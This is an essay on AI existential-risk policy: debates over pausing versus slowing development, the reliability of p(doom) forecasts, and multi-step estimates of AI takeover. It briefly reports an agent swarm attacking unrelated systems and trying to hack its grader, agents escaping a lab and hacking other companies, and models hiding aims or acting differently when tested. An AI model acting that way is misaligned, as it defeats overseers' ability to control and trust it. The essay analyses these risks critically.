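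Still, Coral is right to reject Amber's way of avoiding the problem. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, because otherwise Amber can't win. Coral replies that someone might get away with this once in a lifetime, but such assumptions soon pile up. A plan that needs five independent pieces of luck, each with a 50% chance, will work about 3% of the time.

### Slowing the car or stopping it

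People who believe in a threshold usually want very large measures. To get from 99% to 10%, a policy would have to divide the odds of doom by about 900, as much as 25 of the modest measures would together. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI therefore aims for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, and warns that the usual political process would grind most legislation down "into ineffective compromises". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still hold, in *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe.

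The mathematician Olle Häggström applies similar reasoning to Amodei's proposal to slow down. He imagines driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. In this analogy, Amodei would slow to about 50 km/h, and Häggström answers, "You need to stop the car!" When Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new model in AI research, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the waits add 84 days in total.

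This comparison depends heavily on the fog. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h shortens it by about 70%, which would save a driver who can see a little way ahead. Amodei thinks extra time would improve the view, because researchers can learn so much from current models. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "capability restraint" from "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step is. In Häggström's analogy, restraint is the brake and risk evaluation is the view through the windscreen. Light braking may be enough when risk evaluation is good, but only stopping is safe when there is none.

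The proposed waits may also be too short to make the risk very small. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends requiring by law would delay it by about two months. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These are medians of very wide distributions. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He still welcomes the short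 waits, partly as practice for longer ones.

Aiming only for a global pause is also risky. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticises the position that a company should "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever its rivals do. He agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but he wants a fallback in which the companies that care most about alignment are ahead and use their lead for safety research at the last moment. If a pause is 20% likely, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with it and 30% without it, the overall chance of survival is 42%. A campaign that raised the chance of a pause to 22% but lowered the chance of survival without one to 20% would reduce the overall chance to about 35%.

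Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop training and resume if nobody follows. It would move its staff to alignment and product work rather than dismiss them, so it would keep most of the fallback. That seems a good answer to Alexander's arithmetic, but less of an answer to Häggström, who thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

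### The climb to Armageddon

The threshold argument implies that small measures are at worst wasted. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that such measures may be harmful. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and take her higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up, so a bystander shouldn't give her the chalk.

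The argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen. For precision, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
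4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The second and third premises are about expectations, so the possibility that a late failure does little damage doesn't refute them. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful.

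Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimism* denies that failure is certain. Making disasters rarer isn't enough for this, since a longer wait for the next disaster is exactly what makes it worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles:

- Every safeguard passes through fallible people, rules or switches, which puts a limit on its reliability.
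- Near-perfect safety needs ever finer control, like hitting an ever smaller part of a dartboard, while a powerful system can do damage without any precision.
- If AI strengthens defence and attack equally, the balance will still fluctuate, and a brief advantage for attack does more harm the later it comes.

*Mitigation* means accepting that failure will come and trying to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles and may also change when failures happen. Suppose that damage grows with the square of time. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year two or year eight, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 34. They allow that some measures could pass the test. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could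 also grab them as she fell.

*Holism* means considering more than the first failure. In one version, people learn more from a serious accident than from a minor one. In another, the benefits of AI outweigh the disasters. A third uses the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack is larger, but obviously we should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree if the later attacks are certain and unaffected by the first. They reply that in AI it isn't clear that later disasters are certain or unaffected by earlier ones, since a small disaster might make a larger one less likely.

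### Where the argument gives way

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a postponed one would kill a million. If failure is certain, postponing it multiplies the expected deaths by 100. But if the safeguards also give us a better than 99% chance of never having the later failure, they save lives on average. Cappelen and colleagues are right that "fewer accidents" doesn't meet this demanding standard. Whether AI safety can meet it is an open question, but the first premise assumes that it can't.

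The comparison also assumes that the early failure replaces the later one. A climber with a broken leg stops climbing, but AI developers may carry on after a small disaster, and then the world suffers both the small disaster and the large one. So the argument works only if small failures make people stop or become much more careful. If people respond that well, they may also learn how to prevent the large failure, which makes the first premise harder to believe.

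In 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and there was little economic damage. Amodei thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the entire internet. This supports the second premise. The incident was also one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown, so a small failure made at least one developer more cautious. But the delay that followed at Anthropic was short. If a larger scare would lead to a much longer delay, preventing small scares has a real downside, though deliberately allowing them would be a reckless way to get that delay.

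The argument is weakest against measures that limit capability directly, because a cap on the pace of development or a ban on some kinds of research doesn't help the climber get higher. Cappelen and colleagues list bans and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences, along with moving effort away from some safety work. On this reading, they come close to Häggström's conclusion, since both would rather stop the climb than make it more comfortable. Cappelen and colleagues also present the argument as a puzzle, because seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. A reader who rejects the conclusion still has to say which premise is false.

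### Safer systems, wider use

A safeguard can also backfire when no failure is certain, because people who feel better protected often take more risks (risk compensation). A company that trusts its monitoring may release a model sooner, sell it to more customers or let it act with less supervision. Cappelen and colleagues describe another way this can happen, in which AI that seems safe attracts more funding, which pays for faster progress towards dangerous AI. They also suggest that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aeroplanes and so to deadlier crashes. Most people think the benefits of air travel justify that risk, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive to benefit from AI.

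When the risks are small, the total is roughly the risk per use multiplied by the amount of use. A measure that cuts the risk per use by 20% then backfires if it leads people to use the system more than 25% more, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A measure that stops nine failures in ten backfires only if use grows more than tenfold. Increased use therefore cancels out weak measures much more easily, which is a problem for a strategy made up of many of them. Five measures that each remove 20% of the remaining risk would together lose all their benefit if use slightly more than tripled.

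Some people want this extra speed. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts it as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In the dialogue about drones, Amber hopes that good security practice will make development faster, but Coral replies that anyone with the same tools can turn a fast, careful method into an even faster careless one.

More use doesn't always cancel a safeguard's benefit. If a company would have deployed the model anyway because a rival was about to, the safeguard reduces risk by roughly its full amount. More use also offsets less of the benefit if regulators limit use and don't loosen those limits whenever a company adds a safeguard. Laboratory measurements of the fraction of risk that remains leave out changes in people's behaviour, so an estimate of a policy's effect has to account for those changes.

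### Telling a threshold from gradual improvement

If extinction were the only test of Yudkowsky's view, nobody could learn from it in time. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy complains that its researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before doom. Another replies that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path, since we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. A third comment points out that a forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. This seems right, and someone who expects partial measures to fail should likewise be able to say which ones will fail first and at about what level of capability.

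Incidents are harder to interpret. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems in May and were hacking other companies by July. If such incidents became rarer and milder while models grew more capable, that would be some evidence for gradual improvement, though a system that had learned to hide its aims would also cause fewer visible incidents until it was ready to act. Falling numbers would be more convincing if outside investigators could also check what the models were trying to do.

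An experiment could compare the two formulas. Researchers would have a capable model attack a simulated company and count how often it gets past the safeguards. They would first find a measure that lowers its success rate from 20% to 16%. Then they would weaken the other defences until 99% of attacks succeed, and add the same measure again. The success rate should fall to about 79% if risks multiply, but only to 98.7% if odds multiply. A few hundred attempts would distinguish the two results. Repeating the test with stronger attackers would show whether a measure that works today keeps working.

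Such a test has limits, because a simulated break-in isn't a catastrophe and a model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. It also has to include cases where the attacker usually wins, because at a baseline of 20% or less, where safeguards already stop most attacks, the two formulas give almost the same answer.

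## The case against guiding policy by p(doom)

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about how much partial measures can achieve, but both think it makes sense to ask how far people can shift the odds of catastrophe. Other writers think nobody knows those odds well enough for a government to act on them. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in the most detail, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to using forecasts of AI risk to justify public policy, especially policy that restricts what people may do, but they don't mind if academics or companies make such forecasts.

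### Frequencies, models and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for the evidence behind probabilities about AI, because most probabilities come from a sound method and so any number seems authoritative. We would ask for evidence if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Shendruk similarly objects that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds like inside knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

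The most common way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers (the reference class). Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can accept. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock points out that Greece leaving the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main things we don't know.

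A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a trusted model, as with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten civilisation, but we can estimate how often one happens by extrapolating from the relationship between size and frequency in the thousands of small impacts we have observed. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and how well people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even if they were right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the result.

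Estimates of p(doom) rest on judgment, or as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their written reasons were mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe us out. The forecasters relied least on quantitative models when they estimated the chance of a bad outcome *given* powerful AI. Factoring p(doom) therefore wouldn't answer the objection, because the most important factors would still be guesses.

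Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make a forecaster credible about AI catastrophe, just as skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible about aliens. They add that scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

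Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the true probabilities are all one in a million, almost certainly none will, and the exaggeration is fairly obvious. Such a test can identify people who overstate rare risks in general, but it can't show whether they overstate the risk from AI, so the problem with the alien forecast remains.

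Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out wrong, so an unsure forecaster is wise to answer near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons the estimates might be too low, but set them aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for debating legislation, but it's a poor way to estimate the risk.

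### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor base the burden of proof on the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would disadvantage everyone who benefits from them. The government would owe those people an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch that the probability of catastrophe is 10% is a weak one. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), cites the opposition to California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but according to the essay, many of the scholars who joined them thought the government was exceeding its authority.

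The principle is hard to apply because permitting a model can also expose people to a risk they never agreed to. Someone who reasonably believes that a company's next model has a 10% chance of killing them can object to a government that allows it. If a reasonable objection is enough to block a policy, it blocks both banning the model and permitting it. For everyday risks, many would agree that restricting people needs more justification than failing to protect them, but this is much less obvious when the risk is that everybody dies.

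Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again. Formal cost-benefit analysis would use the figures more consistently, but this worries them more because, with billions of lives at stake, a guess of even 1% could be enough to justify stopping AI development.

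A reader commenting on the 2024 essay raises a different problem, which is that AI has no clean "no action" baseline. With asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody does anything and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. Climate change has a usable baseline too, because a company with no incentive to cut its emissions can ignore them. With AI, if people do nothing at all, nobody builds it and there is no risk. If companies do build it, they also make it more reliable and easier to control, because customers want products that do what they ask, so we have no reason to expect AI progress without any safety work.

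The commenter goes too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is useless here. For a proposed law, the baseline can be the risk under ordinary commercial development, including whatever safety work companies would do to sell their products. But forecasters then have to predict how much of that work companies would do, a difficulty that asteroid planners don't have.

### Resilience as the alternative

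Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The Knight Institute essay calls these "no regret" policies and sorts them into three groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
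- preparing defences directly, with early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

A fourth group of policies includes open model releases and more competition between developers. These would help if AI turns out to be a "normal" technology like electricity, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them too, cautiously, while staying ready to change course.

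Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a research programme for a new non-profit, STABL. They chart people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits. Many AI executives take AI's power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. A third group takes the bottlenecks seriously and wants to fit AI into professions and institutions as they are. People in the missing quadrant take both seriously and want to reform the institutions.

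The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work when somebody has a badly aligned model or uses a well-aligned one maliciously. Their portfolio includes alignment, but they consider resilience its most neglected part and say it "must become central". They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which would provide evidence for at least one estimate that is now a guess.

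This strategy combines many partial measures without multiplying probabilities. It seems sensible for attacks and accidents that society can absorb, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted that resilience may do very little against a hostile AI system that can search for the survivors. Whether resilience should be central therefore depends on how likely that kind of catastrophe is compared with the others, and Kapoor and colleagues can't settle that without some judgment of probability.

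### The die with three unseen faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would keep asking experts for probabilities but thinks the answers hide too much. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance. With a die, randomness is not knowing which face will land upwards, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but Lohn thinks ignorance accounts for much more of the uncertainty in AI risk.

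Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- You know of one star on six faces, so the evidence *for* a star amounts to 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so if the hidden faces are similar, the probability is 1/3.
- Only two faces definitely have no star, so up to four could have one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

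The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen faces. Turn them over and all three answers become the same number.

For AI, Lohn would describe an expert's view with a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. They add up to one. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
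|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| No ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The last two experts would both answer "25%" if asked for their p(doom). The first claims to know everything relevant and sees one chance in four of catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence in either direction and can't rule much out. A policymaker should probably treat the two estimates differently. More research can't change the first expert's estimate, so the policymaker only has to decide how much protection to put in place. Research, or extra time to do it, is much more valuable in the second case because it could change the estimate enormously.

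Triplets can also change how a disagreement looks. Lohn discusses a sceptical and a concerned group of forecasters, who put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% respectively. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures. The groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the forecasters the extra questions. Their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

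The method also has problems. Lohn's formula for probability divides up the ignorance in proportion to the existing evidence, however little there is. An expert with slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it would therefore get a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly instead would give the first expert 25% and the second about 50%. Combining experts' views is also awkward. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or about 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst picks.

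Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The practical advice is easier to accept, which is that officials should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. Lohn expects that admitting more ignorance could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and more aggressive policy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat the same ignorance as a reason not to restrict AI.

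### What the forecasts are for

Harford asks why people make these forecasts. Some predictions are small talk, and others are bids for attention or reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, wasn't especially accurate but advertised his successes heavily. Other predictions are meant to help with a decision, but even an accurate number may not be enough. Harford retells a story about a big mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the planners hadn't considered whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

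Even if we knew that p(doom) was exactly 10%, we couldn't tell from that number whether to prepare for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control. Dividing the total into pathways partly solves this problem, provided that the list includes the pathway that matters.

Yudkowsky, whose own estimate is among the highest, also dislikes the use of p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes his complaint that it replaced the made-up AI timelines people used to trade at parties. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Their answers would better show how they think the danger works, but a commenter on the post objects that this question is ambiguous too, starting with "Whose policy?" Someone could answer with a UN treaty or a rule adopted by one regulator, which are very different policies.

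### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, and its decisions only make sense for some levels of risk. Suppose a measure costs *c*, removes a share *r* of the risk, and catastrophe would be a loss of *L*. On a simple cost-benefit view, the measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above

p* = c / (r × L).

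We can value the loss at 100 years of national income, which is low for extinction but keeps the numbers simple. A monitoring scheme that costs a thousandth of one year's income and removes 1% of the risk is then worth it if p(doom) is above 0.1%. A pause that costs two years' income and halves the risk is worth it if p(doom) is above 4%. A government that accepts these estimates but rejects the pause is acting as though p(doom) were below 4%.

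Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet themselves. Their no-regret policies have a threshold of about zero, so recommending those requires no estimate. But open releases help in some futures and hurt in others, and recommending them, however cautiously, assumes that the futures where they hurt are unlikely enough. In another comment on their 2024 essay, a reader similarly asks how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the uncertainty is as deep as they say.

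In *p(doom)*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that nobody can estimate the risk well but still thinks it deserves attention. He replies that dismissing the risk for lack of a good estimate confuses what we can know with what can happen. We can't put a good number on the danger from synthetic biology either, but we take precautions. He concludes that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction", which is right, though it doesn't settle how much action to take.

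Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, more usefully argues that an analyst should begin with the decision, because people in policy care about p(doom) for its effect on what they would give up to reduce the risk. The analyst would first find the thresholds at which the choice would change, then see where the plausible estimates fall. If the government would do the same thing at any p(doom) between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate is in that range, there is no reason to argue about the exact figure.

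The threshold method works well for cheap measures. Someone who puts p(doom) at 2% and someone who puts it at 95% should both want the monitoring scheme above. The method works badly for the pause, because serious estimates fall on both sides of its 4% threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about such expensive and restrictive policies, so the method answers only part of their objection. The thresholds also depend on *r*, the measure's effect, which may be as uncertain as the risk.

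### Is a difference easier to judge?

Perhaps governments can choose between two policies without knowing the overall level of risk, as long as they know which policy leaves us safer and by how much. This also avoids the baseline problem, because the estimates for both policies can include the safety work that companies would do anyway. According to the Knight Institute essay, policymakers and advisory bodies already find this kind of comparison, known as "marginal risk", useful for weighing openly released models against ones whose developers keep control of them.

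When two measures cost the same and act on the same pathway to catastrophe, policymakers can compare them without knowing the baseline risk, because the one that leaves a smaller fraction of that risk is better at any baseline.

Judging whether a measure is worth its cost usually requires an estimate of p(doom) itself, because the size of the reduction depends on the baseline. If the baseline could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and a measure removes a given fraction of the risk, the number of percentage points it removes also has a fiftyfold range. The reduction would be less uncertain than the baseline only if the measure removed about the same number of percentage points whatever the baseline, and there's no general reason to expect that.

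The *direction* of the effect can depend on the level too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but would otherwise create new dangers. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Suppose licences would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% if superintelligence is coming and is hard to control, and would raise it from 1% to 2% otherwise. If *q* is the probability of the first case, the change in total risk, in percentage points, is

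−20q + (1 − q).

Licences reduce the risk if *q* is above about 4.8% and increase it if *q* is lower. At 10% they remove 1.1 percentage points, and at 2% they add about 0.6. Two people who agree on all four conditional risks could still disagree about whether licences reduce the risk, because they disagree about *q*. When estimates fall on both sides of a threshold like this, Englander would break the question into parts, find the parts that could change the decision, and ask the people who know most about each.

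## Does breaking the argument into steps give a sound estimate?

Englander advises breaking the question into parts, which Joseph Carlsmith had already done for AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith splits the argument for doom into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. These factors are steps towards catastrophe, not the fractions of risk that remain after safety measures, though a measure can only help by making at least one of the steps less likely.

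### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

The table gives his probability that each premise holds by 2070, assuming the premises above it do. It also gives rough figures from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and lists some actions that could lower each probability.

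| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 85% | Limits on computing power or research |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | Liability, or safer tools that do the same jobs |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | Alignment research |
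| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | Testing, monitoring and limits on access |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | Incident response, shutdown plans and defences |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | Almost nothing |

Carlsmith's product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

Carlsmith gets about 1% with low-end figures for the premises and about 40% with high-end figures. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that a year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figure covers only misaligned AI that seeks power, so it leaves out catastrophes that people cause with obedient AI. It also accounts for the safety work Carlsmith expects people to do, so it isn't a baseline risk without that work.

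No policy will change the last premise much, because it is a judgment about value. The first premise is awkward because it has a deadline. A treaty that delayed APS systems from 2060 to 2080 would greatly reduce the estimate for 2070, but if nothing else changed, the same catastrophe could happen later. Soares seems to think people would use the extra time well, since he told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

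Soares's six probabilities multiply to about 69%, more than 13 times Carlsmith's total. Together, the premises about how hard alignment is and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into humanity permanently losing power account for a factor of more than five of that gap. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did after Covid-19. Carlsmith replies that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, the backlash could include research bans and threats of war against countries that kept building AI. Still, he was considering a higher probability for this premise, because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

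### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists the ways humanity might avoid disaster rather than the steps that lead to it. It counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, and it covers the next few thousand years. The longer time span alone should make its estimates of p(doom) higher than one that stops at 2070.

| Survival story | Main obstacle | Policy response | Chance it works |
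|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Rapid progress, money and talent | Concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation | 10% |
| Humanity bans the research | Disagreement about the danger, and a race for the rewards | Make accidents more likely to lead to a ban | 20% |
| Powerful AI has goals that don't require destroying us | Competition for resources and control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems as partners | 50% |
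| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Fallible people and switches | Better tools for detection and shutdown | 40% |

The last column belongs to an imaginary "alignment fan", one of several characters whose estimates Cappelen and colleagues work out. Each figure assumes that the stories above it have failed. Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four fail, so the alignment fan's p(doom) is

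0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

A strong optimist who gives each survival story a 90% chance gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this as the ratio between the chances of survival. Those are 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, which differ by a factor of about three.

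Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because a lower estimate takes a lot of confidence in the survival stories. Someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance of saving us must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75% to get the risk below 5%. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying why they expect to survive it. But the estimate depends on the number of stories. If each has a 50% chance of saving us, four stories leave a risk of 6.25%, and a fifth would lower it to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an "other" category but leave it to the reader to fill in.

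The policy responses can also work against each other. As in the rock-climbing argument, preventing a small disaster can make a larger one more likely, here because without the small disaster nobody sees a reason to ban further research. Cappelen and colleagues therefore recommend work on "accident leveraging", or raising the chance that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They also see a reason to favor making companies liable after accidents over licensing models in advance.

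On the alignment fan's figures, this side effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of better monitoring. If monitoring raises the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50%, the risk falls from 21.6% to 18%. If it also prevented so many accidents that the chance of a ban fell from 20% to 5%, the risk would be 21.4%, and nearly all the benefit would be gone. A smaller drop in the chance of a ban would leave more of the benefit.

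Past accidents don't show how large the effect would be. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but that cars kill more than a million people a year and haven't been banned. A ban on dangerous AI might also have to last for a thousand years, which none of these reactions has had to do.

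### Eleven claims and three adjustments

A long list of steps can matter less than what the forecaster does with the result. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, lists 11 claims that people use to reject the case for doom, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that an unaligned superintelligence would spare us. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gave probabilities to these claims and combined them in a flowchart. Less than two weeks later, Robins raised the headline figure to 3.38%, and Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* links to this revised version.

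In the revised version, the claims themselves led to 37.5%, which Robins calls his "inside view". This seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three factors for outside evidence: 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, 0.2 because forecasters with excellent records (superforecasters) aren't very worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried either. The result was

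37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%.

Robins called these Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it should multiply the odds, not the probability. The correct calculation gives about 5.1%. The method also could never have given an answer above 9%, whatever Robins thought of the 11 claims, because the three factors multiply to 0.09.

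In August 2026, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised the inside view to 42.22%. He dropped the factor for failed predictions, since nobody could be around to observe a successful one, and the factor for insiders, many of whom now warn of catastrophe. He kept the superforecasters, whose median was 0.88%, but now took a weighted average:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%.

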